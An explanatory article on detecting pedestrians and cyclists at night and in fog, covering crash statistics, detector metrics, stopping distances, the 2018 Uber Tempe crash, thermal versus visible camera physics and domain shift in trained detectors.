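# Detecting pedestrians and cyclists in poor visibility: cameras, thermal sensing, radar and the reliability of learned perception

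## What must a vehicle do to avoid hitting a person it can barely see?

Pedestrian detection means automatically finding people on or near a road in data from a vehicle's sensors. Carmakers use it to trigger emergency braking in ordinary cars, and developers of self-driving vehicles need it wherever people walk or cycle. The detector is a neural network trained on many thousands of images in which people have marked pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles by hand. These networks do well in clear daylight and worst at night and in fog, snow and glare, when human drivers also most need help.

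Vulnerable road users are people on the road without a vehicle body to protect them, mostly pedestrians and cyclists. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning*, note that the term now also includes wheelchair users, scooter riders and people with strollers or luggage. Most vulnerable road users are small in the image and change speed and direction abruptly, so they are hard to detect and track. Cyclists also tend to be harder for drivers to see, according to *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), a government factsheet. European statistics also count moped riders and motorcyclists. NTUA, the Athens university that helped compile the figures, reports that vulnerable road users under this wider definition make up 48% of road deaths in the EU.

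A driver-assistance system steps in only for particular tasks or dangers while a human drives, whereas an automated driving system does all of the driving on the roads and in the conditions its developer has approved. Pedestrian automatic emergency braking is a form of driver assistance. It brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision with a pedestrian, while a forward collision warning only alerts the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires pedestrian automatic emergency braking in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Under that rule, the system warns the driver, brakes if the driver does not respond, and adds braking force if the driver presses the pedal too lightly.

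If an assistance system misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still see them. An automated vehicle with nobody at the wheel lacks that backup, so it must miss pedestrians much less often.

### Deaths after dark

In the United States, 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in 2024. According to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), 76% of these deaths happened in the dark, 20% in daylight and the rest at dawn or dusk. The 1,103 cyclist deaths that year were split more evenly, with 52% in the dark and 44% in daylight, according to NHTSA's *Bicyclists and Other Cyclists* (2026), which also counts riders of motorised bicycles. Five-year figures from the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center are similar, with 76.3% of pedestrian deaths and 49.7% of cyclist deaths in the dark, so 2024 was not unusual.

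"Dark" here includes streets with working lamps. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) reports that about 87% of pedestrian deaths among people aged 16 to 44 happen in the dark, compared with about half among children under 16 and people aged 75 and over. The share is 83% on interstate highways and 55% on local streets. The report also projects a 7% fall in all pedestrian deaths for 2025, to 6,732, based on state counts that run slightly higher than the federal ones.

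It is harder to say how much of this is due to darkness itself. Jackson and colleagues point out that there are no good national figures for how far Americans walk by day or by night. Alcohol also plays a part. In an estimated 27% of fatal pedestrian crashes, the pedestrian's blood alcohol level was at or above the usual legal limit for driving. But NHTSA also found that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, compared with only about half of pedestrian injuries. Pedestrians hit at night are therefore more likely to die than those hit by day, which is consistent with faster roads and with drivers braking late or not at all. About 65% of the deaths involve the front of a car or light truck, the kind of collision that emergency braking can address.

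### From signal to brakes

A sensor has to register a person before the car can brake for them. An ordinary camera needs light from headlamps or street lamps to reflect off the person into the lens. A radar needs an echo of its own radio waves, and a thermal camera needs the person to be warmer or cooler than the background. If the signal does not stand out from the noise, later processing cannot recover it.

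A detector then turns each camera frame into boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A single frame gives no speed or direction, so a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one object with a position, a heading and a velocity. A prediction module uses that track to estimate where the person is likely to be over the next few seconds. Zhang and colleagues arrange the research on camera-based safety in much the same order, from perception to motion to intent, such as whether a person at the kerb means to cross.

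The software then compares the person's predicted path with the car's own. If the two meet too soon, it commands the brakes, which need a moment to build up pressure. Every stage takes time, and a mistake in any of them can lead to a collision even if the others work correctly. After a collision or a near miss, investigators therefore have to check separately whether a sensor received a usable signal, whether the detector found the person, and whether the vehicle braked in time.

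### Boxes, scores and thresholds

A colour image reaches the detector as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes the grid through many layers of computation and outputs a long list of candidate boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a class such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Several candidates usually cover the same person, so many detectors keep the highest-scoring one and discard the others that overlap it heavily. Engineers also set a threshold, and the software ignores every box that scores below it. A person in a dark coat at the edge of the headlight beam may well get a box with a score of only 0.3, so whether the car ever reacts depends on the threshold.

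Researchers test a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by hand. They usually measure agreement by intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Many benchmarks count a value of 0.5 or more as a match. If a person is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall in the image, a detector's box of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far to one side shares 3,000 pixels with the hand-drawn box, out of 5,000 that the two cover. The overlap is 0.6, so the box counts as a match. At 14 pixels off, the overlap drops to 0.48, and the test records both a miss and a false positive, even though the detector responded to something. For a distant person only 10 pixels wide, an error of 4 pixels is enough to lose the match.

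Once each box is matched to a person or left unmatched, the scores follow from three counts: true positives (TP, boxes that match a person), false positives (FP, boxes that match nobody) and false negatives (FN, people without a matching box).

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the people present that it finds. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. The invented example below, with 100 people in a set of test images, shows the typical pattern.

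| Threshold | People found | False positives | Precision | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 3 | 95% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 92 | 138 | 40% | 8% |

The detector is the same in all three rows. A miss rate therefore means little without the threshold, or the number of false positives, that goes with it. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers lower it step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. With p(r) for the precision at recall r, this average precision is

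AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

and a perfect detector reaches 1, or 100%. Work on paired visible and thermal images mostly uses the log-average miss rate instead, the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine fixed false-positive levels, where lower is better.

None of these scores reflects distance or time. Missing a person at 15 m counts the same as missing one at 80 m, and forty frames of a single approach count as forty separate results, even though they show only one encounter.

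A false-positive rate that looks small on a benchmark can be unusable on the road. At 30 frames a second, a detector that draws one false box in every ten frames reports three false pedestrians a second. A car can't brake for each one, because stopping hard for a shadow risks a rear-end collision. Trackers therefore wait until a detection has persisted over several frames, and braking requires more certainty than a warning does, but both precautions delay the response.

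### How far ahead the car has to see

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts. During the delay t before the brakes bite, the car keeps its speed v and covers v·t. After that it slows at a steady rate a, and covers v²/(2a) before it stands still:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, a vehicle travels 8.3 m during a half-second delay before braking. Hard braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road takes another 19.8 m, for a total of about 28 m. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², braking takes 46.3 m and the total is about 55 m. Braking distance increases with the square of speed.

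| Speed | Stopping distance at 7 m/s² | Stopping distance at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 14 m | 26 m |
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 55 m |
| 80 km/h | 46 m | 93 m |
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 142 m |

Low-beam headlights do not always reach that far. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, has tested about a thousand headlight systems. IIHS (2021) reported low-beam ranges from 125 feet to 460 feet (38 m to 140 m), with an average of just over 200 feet (61 m). At the average range, and with the half-second delay, a car can stop within the lit distance at speeds up to about 93 km/h on a dry road, but only up to about 64 km/h on a slippery one. At the shortest range, the limits are about 71 km/h on a dry road and 49 km/h on a slippery one.

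Even these limits are probably optimistic for a car that relies on an ordinary camera. IIHS engineers measure how far the headlights provide at least 5 lux at a height of 10 inches (25 cm) above the ground. For comparison, the end of twilight on a clear day is about 3 lux. At the far end of that range, enough light may fall on a person's shins but very little on a dark jacket. A half-second delay is also realistic only if the detector responds almost as soon as the person enters the light. Street lamps and high beams extend the range, and radar and thermal cameras don't depend on headlights.

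Braking helps even when it starts too late for a full stop. Suppose the car at 60 km/h on the dry road is 20 m from a person when the half-second delay begins. It would hit a person who stayed in the lane at just under 40 km/h instead of 60. Braking also delays the car's arrival, so someone walking across may have left the lane by then.

### Tempe, March 2018

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows each step in the chain in unusual detail because the vehicle recorded what its software computed. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled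 by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 on which Uber had installed an experimental automated driving system, with one human operator to supervise it. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and one lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Class the software assigned | Predicted path and action |
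|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle (by radar) | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object (by lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
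| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency, but the software holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | Alert sounds; gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

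The radar registered the woman when the car was about 107 m away, which left enough room to stop. By the formula above, a stop from that speed takes about 38 m on a dry road. In the forward camera recordings, she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, first her shoes and then the rims of the bicycle's wheels. The car was then roughly 38 m away, so a system that had to wait for that image would have had almost no margin for stopping. A person could see farther there than the video suggests. A police officer who drove the same car towards the spot at walking pace a few nights later could make out a colleague in dark clothing from 194 m (637 feet).

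The software tracked an object at her position until the crash but never classified it as a pedestrian. Its handling of the changing labels was worse than the labels themselves. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. The car had more than four seconds of positions that showed a person walking steadily across the road, yet it did not place her in its path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

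The braking logic failed for a different reason. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt onset of braking. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after the pause, the car used it. If not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

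When the pause began, the woman was about 22 m ahead. At Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², the car would have needed nearly 27 m to stop even with no delay, so it could not have stopped in time. The tyres and road would have allowed about 9 m/s². Braking at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay would still have reduced the impact speed to roughly 50 km/h, compared with the 63 km/h at which the car struck her.

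The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The agency also faulted Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, Arizona's limited supervision of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did. Putting the operator first is fair, since an attentive one would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But she was there because Uber expected its software to fail sometimes, and the company's system gave her no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

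Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's classification changes, allows for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and brakes hard even when it can only reduce the force of a collision. In the company's simulation of the same night, the revised version recognised a pedestrian at 88 m and braked in time. Uber reported that removing the one-second pause did not increase false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

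The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated what its braking would have done, with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car braked 1.4 seconds before the time of the actual impact and avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors that detected her as soon as she was in view and within 50 m, which is its most doubtful assumption for a dark road.

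## What do visible and thermal cameras register, and what blinds each?

Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed ideal sensors, but real cameras have limits that depend on the radiation they record. A visible (ordinary colour) camera records mostly reflected light, with wavelengths of about 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). A thermal camera records long-wave infrared radiation, at about 8 to 14 µm, which people, cars and road surfaces give off themselves.

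### Too little light, and too much

The sensor in a visible camera is a grid of light-sensitive cells. During each exposure, every cell converts the light it collects into an electric charge, which the electronics read out as a number. On an unlit road, that light has to come from the car's headlights. It weakens with the square of the distance on the way out, and the light reflected back to the lens weakens in the same way. Jobert, Delubac and colleagues (2024), in *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*, therefore put the total loss at the fourth power of distance. The lens collects one sixteenth as much light from a person at 80 m as from the same person at 40 m. Because the person's image covers a quarter as many pixels, each of those pixels gets a quarter as much light.

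A longer exposure collects more light but blurs whatever moves. At 30 frames a second, each exposure can last at most 33 milliseconds. In 30 milliseconds, a cyclist crossing 20 m ahead at 5 m/s moves 15 cm. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide and spans 50 degrees, that movement smears the cyclist's outline over about 15 pixels, and a person's body at that distance is only about 50 pixels wide. When the car turns, the whole picture blurs.

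Amplifying the signal instead also amplifies the noise. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so if a cell collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N between exposures. With 10,000 photons the variation is 1% of the signal, and with 100 photons it is 10%. If a dark jacket is 5% dimmer than the road behind it, the difference is clear in a single pixel at 10,000 photons but lost in the noise at 100. Averaging over neighbouring pixels helps, but a distant person covers few of them.

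Too much light can also blind a visible camera. Once a cell is full, more light doesn't change its value, so a low sun or an oncoming headlight leaves a white patch without detail. A camera's dynamic range is the range between the darkest and brightest light it can record in one image. A short exposure keeps detail in the bright parts but buries a pedestrian in shadow in noise, while a long exposure shows the pedestrian but loses the bright detail. Many car cameras combine several exposures to widen the range. Even so, light scattered inside the lens spreads a glow around each headlight, which may hide a person beside it. A tunnel exit into low sun is hard for the same reasons. According to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), the thermal camera maker FLIR and the test company VSI Labs included a tunnel exit of this kind when they tested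 a braking system that used radar, visible cameras and thermal cameras.

### Water and dirt on the window

Raindrops affect the two cameras differently. Jobert and colleagues, who work for the thermal sensor maker Lynred and the glassmaker Saint-Gobain, placed single drops of increasing size in front of each camera, covering the image of a pedestrian. Without a drop, the detector's confidence was above 95% in both images. Drops larger than about 3 mm lowered it below the team's 80% threshold in the visible image, while the thermal score did not change at any drop size.

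Water is transparent to visible light, so a drop on a visible camera acts as an extra lens and distorts the picture. But water is opaque to long-wave infrared, so a drop on a thermal camera only shades part of the lens. A 6 mm drop reduced the thermal camera's signal by about 10%. A layer of slush or ice over the whole window would block a thermal camera completely. Mud and packed snow block both types.

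### From heat to a grey image

Warmer surfaces radiate more. The total power per square metre is

E = ε·σ·T⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant, and the emissivity ε is close to 1 for skin, cloth and asphalt. Bare skin at 30 °C gives off about 31% more than a road at 10 °C. A jacket with an outer surface at 12 °C gives off only about 3% more than the same road.

The sensor is a microbolometer, a grid of tiny plates that absorb this radiation. Each plate warms slightly, and a circuit converts the temperature change into an electrical signal. Current sensors need no cooling and can resolve differences of 0.05 °C, according to Jobert and colleagues. General Motors first offered such a camera as a night-vision aid on the Cadillac DeVille in 2000, as *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) recounts. That survey also cites night tests in which a thermal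 camera had a pedestrian detection range of 165 m, compared with 59 m for a camera that relied on reflected near-infrared light from its own lamp.

A thermal camera's raw signal usually has 14 bits per pixel, or 16,384 levels, but most detectors work with 8-bit images, which have 256. If a camera spread those 256 levels evenly from −20 °C (a clear night sky) to 30 °C (a face), each level would span about 0.2 °C, four times the smallest difference the sensor can resolve. Many cameras therefore use an uneven scale that brings out more detail where the scene has little contrast. *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions* (Rivera Velázquez, Khoudour and colleagues, 2022) points out that any such conversion loses information and that results can vary with the method.

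A person in a thermal image is a smooth shape with little texture and no colour, which makes fine details such as facial expression hard to recover. The lack of colour can also prevent false detections. In one scene from Jobert and colleagues, a detector working on the visible image classed pictures of pedestrians on displays as real people. A display gives off heat as a flat panel, so the person printed or projected on it does not appear in the thermal image.

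### How many pixels a person covers

Thermal images have far fewer pixels than visible ones. *ThermalNeRF* (2024) attributes this partly to the lenses, which need expensive materials such as germanium. The height of a person in the image, in pixels, is

n = h·f / (d·p)

where h is the person's height, d the distance, f the focal length of the lens and p the spacing of the pixels on the sensor. An image 640 pixels wide that spans 50 degrees has about 13 pixels per degree. At 50 m, a person 1.7 m tall takes up just under 2 degrees, or about 25 pixels. At 100 m it is about 12. A narrower lens puts more pixels on the person but covers less of the pavement on either side.

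Jobert and colleagues suggest a height of 20 pixels as a cautious minimum for reliable detection. In their field trials with pedestrians and a cyclist, average confidence stayed above 80% out to 90 m with a sensor 320 pixels wide and out to 140 m with one 640 pixels wide. At those distances a person was only about 10 and 15 pixels tall, respectively. Results did not differ significantly between daylight, dusk and darkness. By the stopping distances given earlier, both ranges are slightly too short on a slippery road, 90 m for a car travelling at 80 km/h and 140 m for one at 100 km/h.

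Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2025), from the EU's Joint Research Centre and Lynred, used these trials in a traffic safety simulation. They concluded that thermal cameras with high enough resolution could make rural roads considerably safer for pedestrians. Both papers have authors from a company that sells the sensors, and both rely on trials with a small number of people walking or riding in plain view.

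### When a person is no warmer than the background

Rock, asphalt and brick store the day's heat and release it slowly. In the evening and again in the morning, their temperature can cross that of a person's skin or clothes, and the thermal contrast between them disappears for a while. Researchers call this thermal crossover.

Most of the evidence here for crossover comes from aerial images. *WiSARD* (2023), a set of visible and thermal images for search and rescue, includes people on a rocky shore. A detector trained on thermal images missed them all, while one trained on visible images found them with high confidence. In *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018), a drone survey on one evening found only 7 of 25 people. Across the flights, people went undetected because plants covered them, the ground was about as warm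 as they were, or they were close to hot rocks. A car's camera points along the road and often has sky or distant trees behind a person, so crossover is probably rarer there, but a sun-warmed wall beside a pavement could have the same effect as the rocks.

A well-insulated coat keeps body heat in, so its outer surface stays close to the air temperature. Evaporation cools wet clothes further, so they can match a cold background or look darker than it. The face and hands usually stay warm, but they are small. In the 50-degree image above, a face 20 cm tall covers less than two pixels at 80 m. Cold weather makes exposed skin stand out more, but it also leads people to cover it up.

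### Glass, cold and recalibration

Ordinary glass is opaque to long-wave infrared, so a thermal camera cannot sit behind the windscreen as a visible camera does. Carmakers generally mount it on the bumper, where it gets dirty more easily and a parked car can block its view. Jobert and colleagues instead drilled a hole in a windscreen and fitted a one-inch infrared window, which lets through more than 70% of the radiation. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* warns that a hard winter could be too cold for some thermal cameras, even on a clear day, given manufacturers' minimum operating temperatures.

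The sensor's temperature also drifts, which makes some pixels read too warm and others too cold. Many cameras correct for this by closing a shutter and recording its even surface. Rivera Velázquez and colleagues report that this interrupts the image for an average of half a second every two to three minutes. A car at 80 km/h travels 11 m during that half second. With one pause every two and a half minutes, about 1.7% of all two-second stretches would overlap a pause. Such an overlap is rare in any single encounter but not across a whole fleet. Cameras without a shutter avoid the gap by correcting the image in software. Several members of the Rivera Velázquez team work for ADASKY, which sells such a camera.

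### Heat sources that mislead the camera

Heat from elsewhere in the scene can also interfere with a thermal image. In *The Heat is On*, a paper for a computer security conference in February 2026, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues reported that some heat sources, whether present by chance or placed on purpose, can hide pedestrians or create false ones. The weaknesses lie in the camera's optics and signal processing, so the image is already wrong when it reaches the detection software.

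The study covered three thermal cameras, three detectors for thermal images and two models that combine thermal and visible images. Mean average precision, a detection score averaged over object classes, fell by up to 50% for pedestrian detection from thermal images and by 45% for the combined models, so adding a visible camera gave little protection. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the system missed the pedestrian every time under the worst conditions. False obstacles appeared in up to 91% of attempts, and some lasted for minutes after the heat source had gone.

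Bhupathiraju and colleagues also tested changes to the signal processing as a defence. These reduced the 50% loss to 4% and removed the false images in all of their outdoor tests. The failure rates come from deliberate attacks, so they do not indicate how often ordinary heat sources hide people. But they give reason to doubt that a thermal camera will always show a warm person in the dark.

### Fog

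Fog weakens the light from a person and adds light of its own. A standard model describes both effects:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

I is the brightness the camera records, J is the brightness the person would have without fog, and A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of light that gets through a distance d. The extinction coefficient β measures how strongly each metre of fog weakens the light. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of a light beam remains, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility (*Light Transmission in Fog*, 2019).

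With 50 m visibility, the extinction coefficient β is about 0.06 per metre, so the transmission at 30 m is exp(−1.8), or about 17%. Suppose a jacket has a brightness of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, the road behind it 40 and the fog 200. The camera then records about 170 for the jacket and 174 for the road. The fog adds the same amount to both, so the difference between them shrinks in proportion to the transmission, from 20 to just over 3.

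At night the loss is greater, because light from the headlights crosses the fog on the way out and again on the way back. If a fraction t of the direct light survives one crossing, t² survives both. The headlights also light up the fog close to the car, which is why high beams can make the view worse.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 30 m in daylight | Direct headlight return from 30 m, relative to clear air |
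|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 64% | 41% |
| 100 m | 41% | 17% |
| 50 m | 17% | 3% |
| 20 m | 1% | 0.01% |

The same model applies to a thermal camera, with A as the fog's own radiation, but β can be much smaller. Particles scatter little radiation when they are far smaller than its wavelength, but particles larger than the wavelength block all wavelengths about equally. (Radar waves are millimetres long, so even large fog droplets are small by comparison.) *Vertical Structure in Atmospheric Fog and Haze* reports a mean particle radius of about 0.2 µm in haze over West Germany in 1976, much smaller than a thermal wavelength of 10 µm. The most common droplets in fog that forms over cooling land are 1 to 10 µm across, according to *Light Transmission in Fog*. In sea fog they are 10 to 20 µm across, so the thermal camera has much less of an advantage.

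A single fog can change from one type to the other within hours. Klein and Dabas (2014), in *Relationship between optical extinction and liquid water content in fogs*, used droplet counts from a site south of Paris to calculate extinction at a wavelength of 11 µm. The same counts give a rough estimate for visible light, assuming each droplet removes twice the light that falls on its cross-section. The table shows both results for the night of 16 November 2010.

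| Time (UTC) | Estimated visibility | Visible contrast left at 100 m | Thermal contrast left at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 800 m | 69% | 97% |
| 22:15 | 430 m | 50% | 88% |
| 00:10 | 170 m | 16% | 26% |

Between the first and last rows, liquid water in the air rose almost fiftyfold. Thermal extinction rose by nearly the same factor because it depends on the total mass of water, most of which was now in a few large droplets. Visible extinction rose only about fivefold because the many small droplets were already blocking visible light at 22:00.

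In field tests with cameras aimed at targets 0.5 to 2 km away, *Optical sensing during low visibility conditions* (Steinvall, Svedbrand and Svensson, 2019) also found that longer wavelengths pass better through haze and fine-droplet fog, but that wavelength made little difference in dense fog, rain and snow. According to modelled ranges in FLIR's *Can Thermal Imaging See Through Fog and Rain?*, a thermal camera sees about four times as far as the eye when visibility is 610 m, but has virtually no advantage when visibility is below about 300 m. FLIR sells thermal cameras, so it has little reason to understate their range. The claim in *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* that fog leaves thermal cameras unaffected is too strong.

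Thermal cameras do much better in tests at short range. Rivera Velázquez and colleagues filmed heated plates and a pedestrian 10 to 25 m away in an artificial fog chamber. With the two narrower lenses, thermal contrast barely changed until visibility fell to about 15 m, then dropped sharply. With the narrowest lens, an off-the-shelf detector still found the pedestrian in at least 90% of images at 13 m visibility. In fog that thick, a visible-light camera would keep only about 1% of an object's contrast at 20 m.

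The small droplets in the chamber probably explain much of the difference. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives mean diameters of 2 µm and 6 µm for the two types of fog this French facility can produce, well below the size typical of sea fog. The distances matter too, because on a dry road a car can stop within 25 m from town speeds but not quite from 60 km/h.

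## Why do detectors trained in clear weather get worse at night, in fog and in snow?

Darkness and fog weaken the signal that reaches a camera and change how people look in the image. A detector can therefore miss a person either because the image no longer holds enough information to tell the person from the background, or because the network has not learned to use the information that is there. More light or another kind of sensor can help in the first case, and better training can help in the second.

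Researchers call the second problem domain shift. Write x for an image and y for the correct boxes in it. Training prepares a detector for images that come from the same probability distribution as the training set, and domain shift means that the images in use do not:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

The same person looks different at night, and the people on the street at night also differ in number, clothing and position. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between day and night images in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*. They used EuroCity Persons, which contains 47,300 street images from 31 European cities, and compared groups of images by the features a detector computes from them. The distance between the day and night images was 34.8, compared with 5.6 between two separate groups of night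 images.

### From a changed image to a missed person

The early layers of a network respond mostly to edges and texture. Engineers once designed such features by hand, and the most popular, the histogram of oriented gradients, records local changes in brightness (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2020, *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection*). Today's networks learn their own features but still rely on local detail. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Geirhos and colleagues showing that networks trained on a large photo collection rely heavily on texture, which limits how well they cope with changed images. Fog and sensor noise erase texture, such as the folds of a coat, well before they hide the coat's outline.

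Many detectors also contain normalisation layers, which rescale each feature value a using a mean μ and a standard deviation σ stored during training:

z = (a − μ) / σ

Suppose an edge feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear images, and a person's outline produces a value of 18. The normalization layer subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so it passes on z = +2, a strong response. Fog that leaves 41% of the contrast reduces the value to 7.4 and z to −0.65, a weaker edge response than average, even though the outline still stands out from its surroundings. Normalizing with the foggy image's own mean and standard deviation (4.1 and 1.6) would bring z back to +2.

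Bad weather is also rare in labelled training data. BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, has 10,000 images with a label for every pixel. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, checked them by hand and found 345 taken at night and only 23 in fog. The dataset's images with bounding boxes are more balanced, and about 40% show night scenes. Training reduces the average error over all images, so a few foggy ones hardly affect the result. Annotators also miss people in dark images, and an unlabelled person counts as background, so the detector learns to ignore others who look similar.

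All of this lowers confidence scores, so people who scored just above the threshold in daylight drop below it. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) took a detector with fixed weights and set its threshold so that it missed 20% of objects on clear days. At night the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. Lowering it brought the miss rate back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false positives per image, too many for any braking system to act on. The threshold is therefore only part of the problem at night, because many real objects score no higher than patches of background, and moving the threshold cannot separate them.

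### How much does detection drop?

Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a set of Swiss road images taken at night and in rain, fog and snow. Compared with clear-weather images from BDD100K, average precision for people fell by 35% to 49% at night, 21% to 27% in rain, 9% to 13% in fog and 1% to 11% in snow. For YOLO11m, one of the better detectors, recall (the share of people it found) fell from 55% by day to 36% at night, while precision (the share of its detections that were correct) hardly changed, from 75% to 74%.

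The small loss in snow is not very surprising, because ACDC's snow images show daytime scenes, some with snow on the ground but none falling, and a dark coat stands out well against white. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well detectors would work in a blizzard.

Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses entirely to weather and lighting. Their experiment can't establish that, because the test images also came from a different country and a different camera than the training images, and none of the detectors had been trained on bad weather.

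### Separating the two causes

A better experiment trains the same detector with and without bad-weather images and tests both versions on the same bad-weather set. Write M(day→night) for the miss rate of a detector trained on day images and tested on night images. The rise in its miss rate after dark then splits into two parts:

M(day→night) − M(day→day) = [M(day→night) − M(night→night)] + [M(night→night) − M(day→day)]

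The first bracket measures domain shift, the part that training on night images removes. The second is the remainder, which includes both the information lost in the dark and any difference in how hard the day and night scenes are.

George and colleagues ran this comparison on EuroCity Persons with two detectors, a specialised pedestrian detector from the Pedestron toolkit and the general-purpose YOLO26. They trained both on daytime images, then fine-tuned a copy of each on real night images (4,000 for Pedestron). The table gives log-average miss rates.

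| Detector and people tested | Day-trained, tested by day | Day-trained, tested at night | Night-trained, tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestron, everyone | 14% | 20% | 14% |
| Pedestron, larger people in plain view | 4% | 11% | 7% |
| YOLO26, everyone | 15% | 19% | 16% |
| YOLO26, larger people in plain view | 4% | 10% | 7% |

For all people in the test set, training on night images removed Pedestron's entire six-point gap and three points of YOLO26's four-point gap. For people who appeared larger in the image and were in plain view, it removed only about half of the gap. Domain shift therefore explains a large part of the night-time loss, but probably not all of it.

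Darkness may still remove information, even though the first row shows a complete recovery. For partly hidden people, the night-trained Pedestron scored 22% at night, better than the day-trained version's 24% by day. Darkness doesn't make hidden people easier to find, so either the night scenes were easier in other ways or the extra training improved the detector generally. Training a third copy further on new daytime images would have shown which.

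The older ACDC experiments include a direct check on lost information. Sakaridis and colleagues collected 4,006 images in bad conditions, each with a clear-weather image of the same place. The task was segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. Annotators first labelled what they could from the bad-weather image alone. They then used the clear image and the surrounding video to label the rest, so the dataset records which regions people could not read in the bad-weather image.

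The scores in the table are for one network, DeepLabv3+, and measure the average overlap between predicted and true regions over 19 classes. In the last column, regions that annotators could not read count as correct.

| Test condition | Trained on clear daytime images | Trained on the test condition | Same, with credit for unreadable regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 46% | 69% | 73% |
| Night | 25% | 59% | 67% |
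| Rain | 50% | 74% | 75% |
| Snow | 42% | 71% | 72% |

Training on 400 images per condition added 23 to 34 points. The unreadable regions accounted for 8 points at night, 4 in fog and about 1.5 in rain and snow. Some of the gain must come from adapting to the new camera and the Swiss streets, because the clear-weather images came from another dataset, Cityscapes. Even so, the images clearly contained much information that the network had not used.

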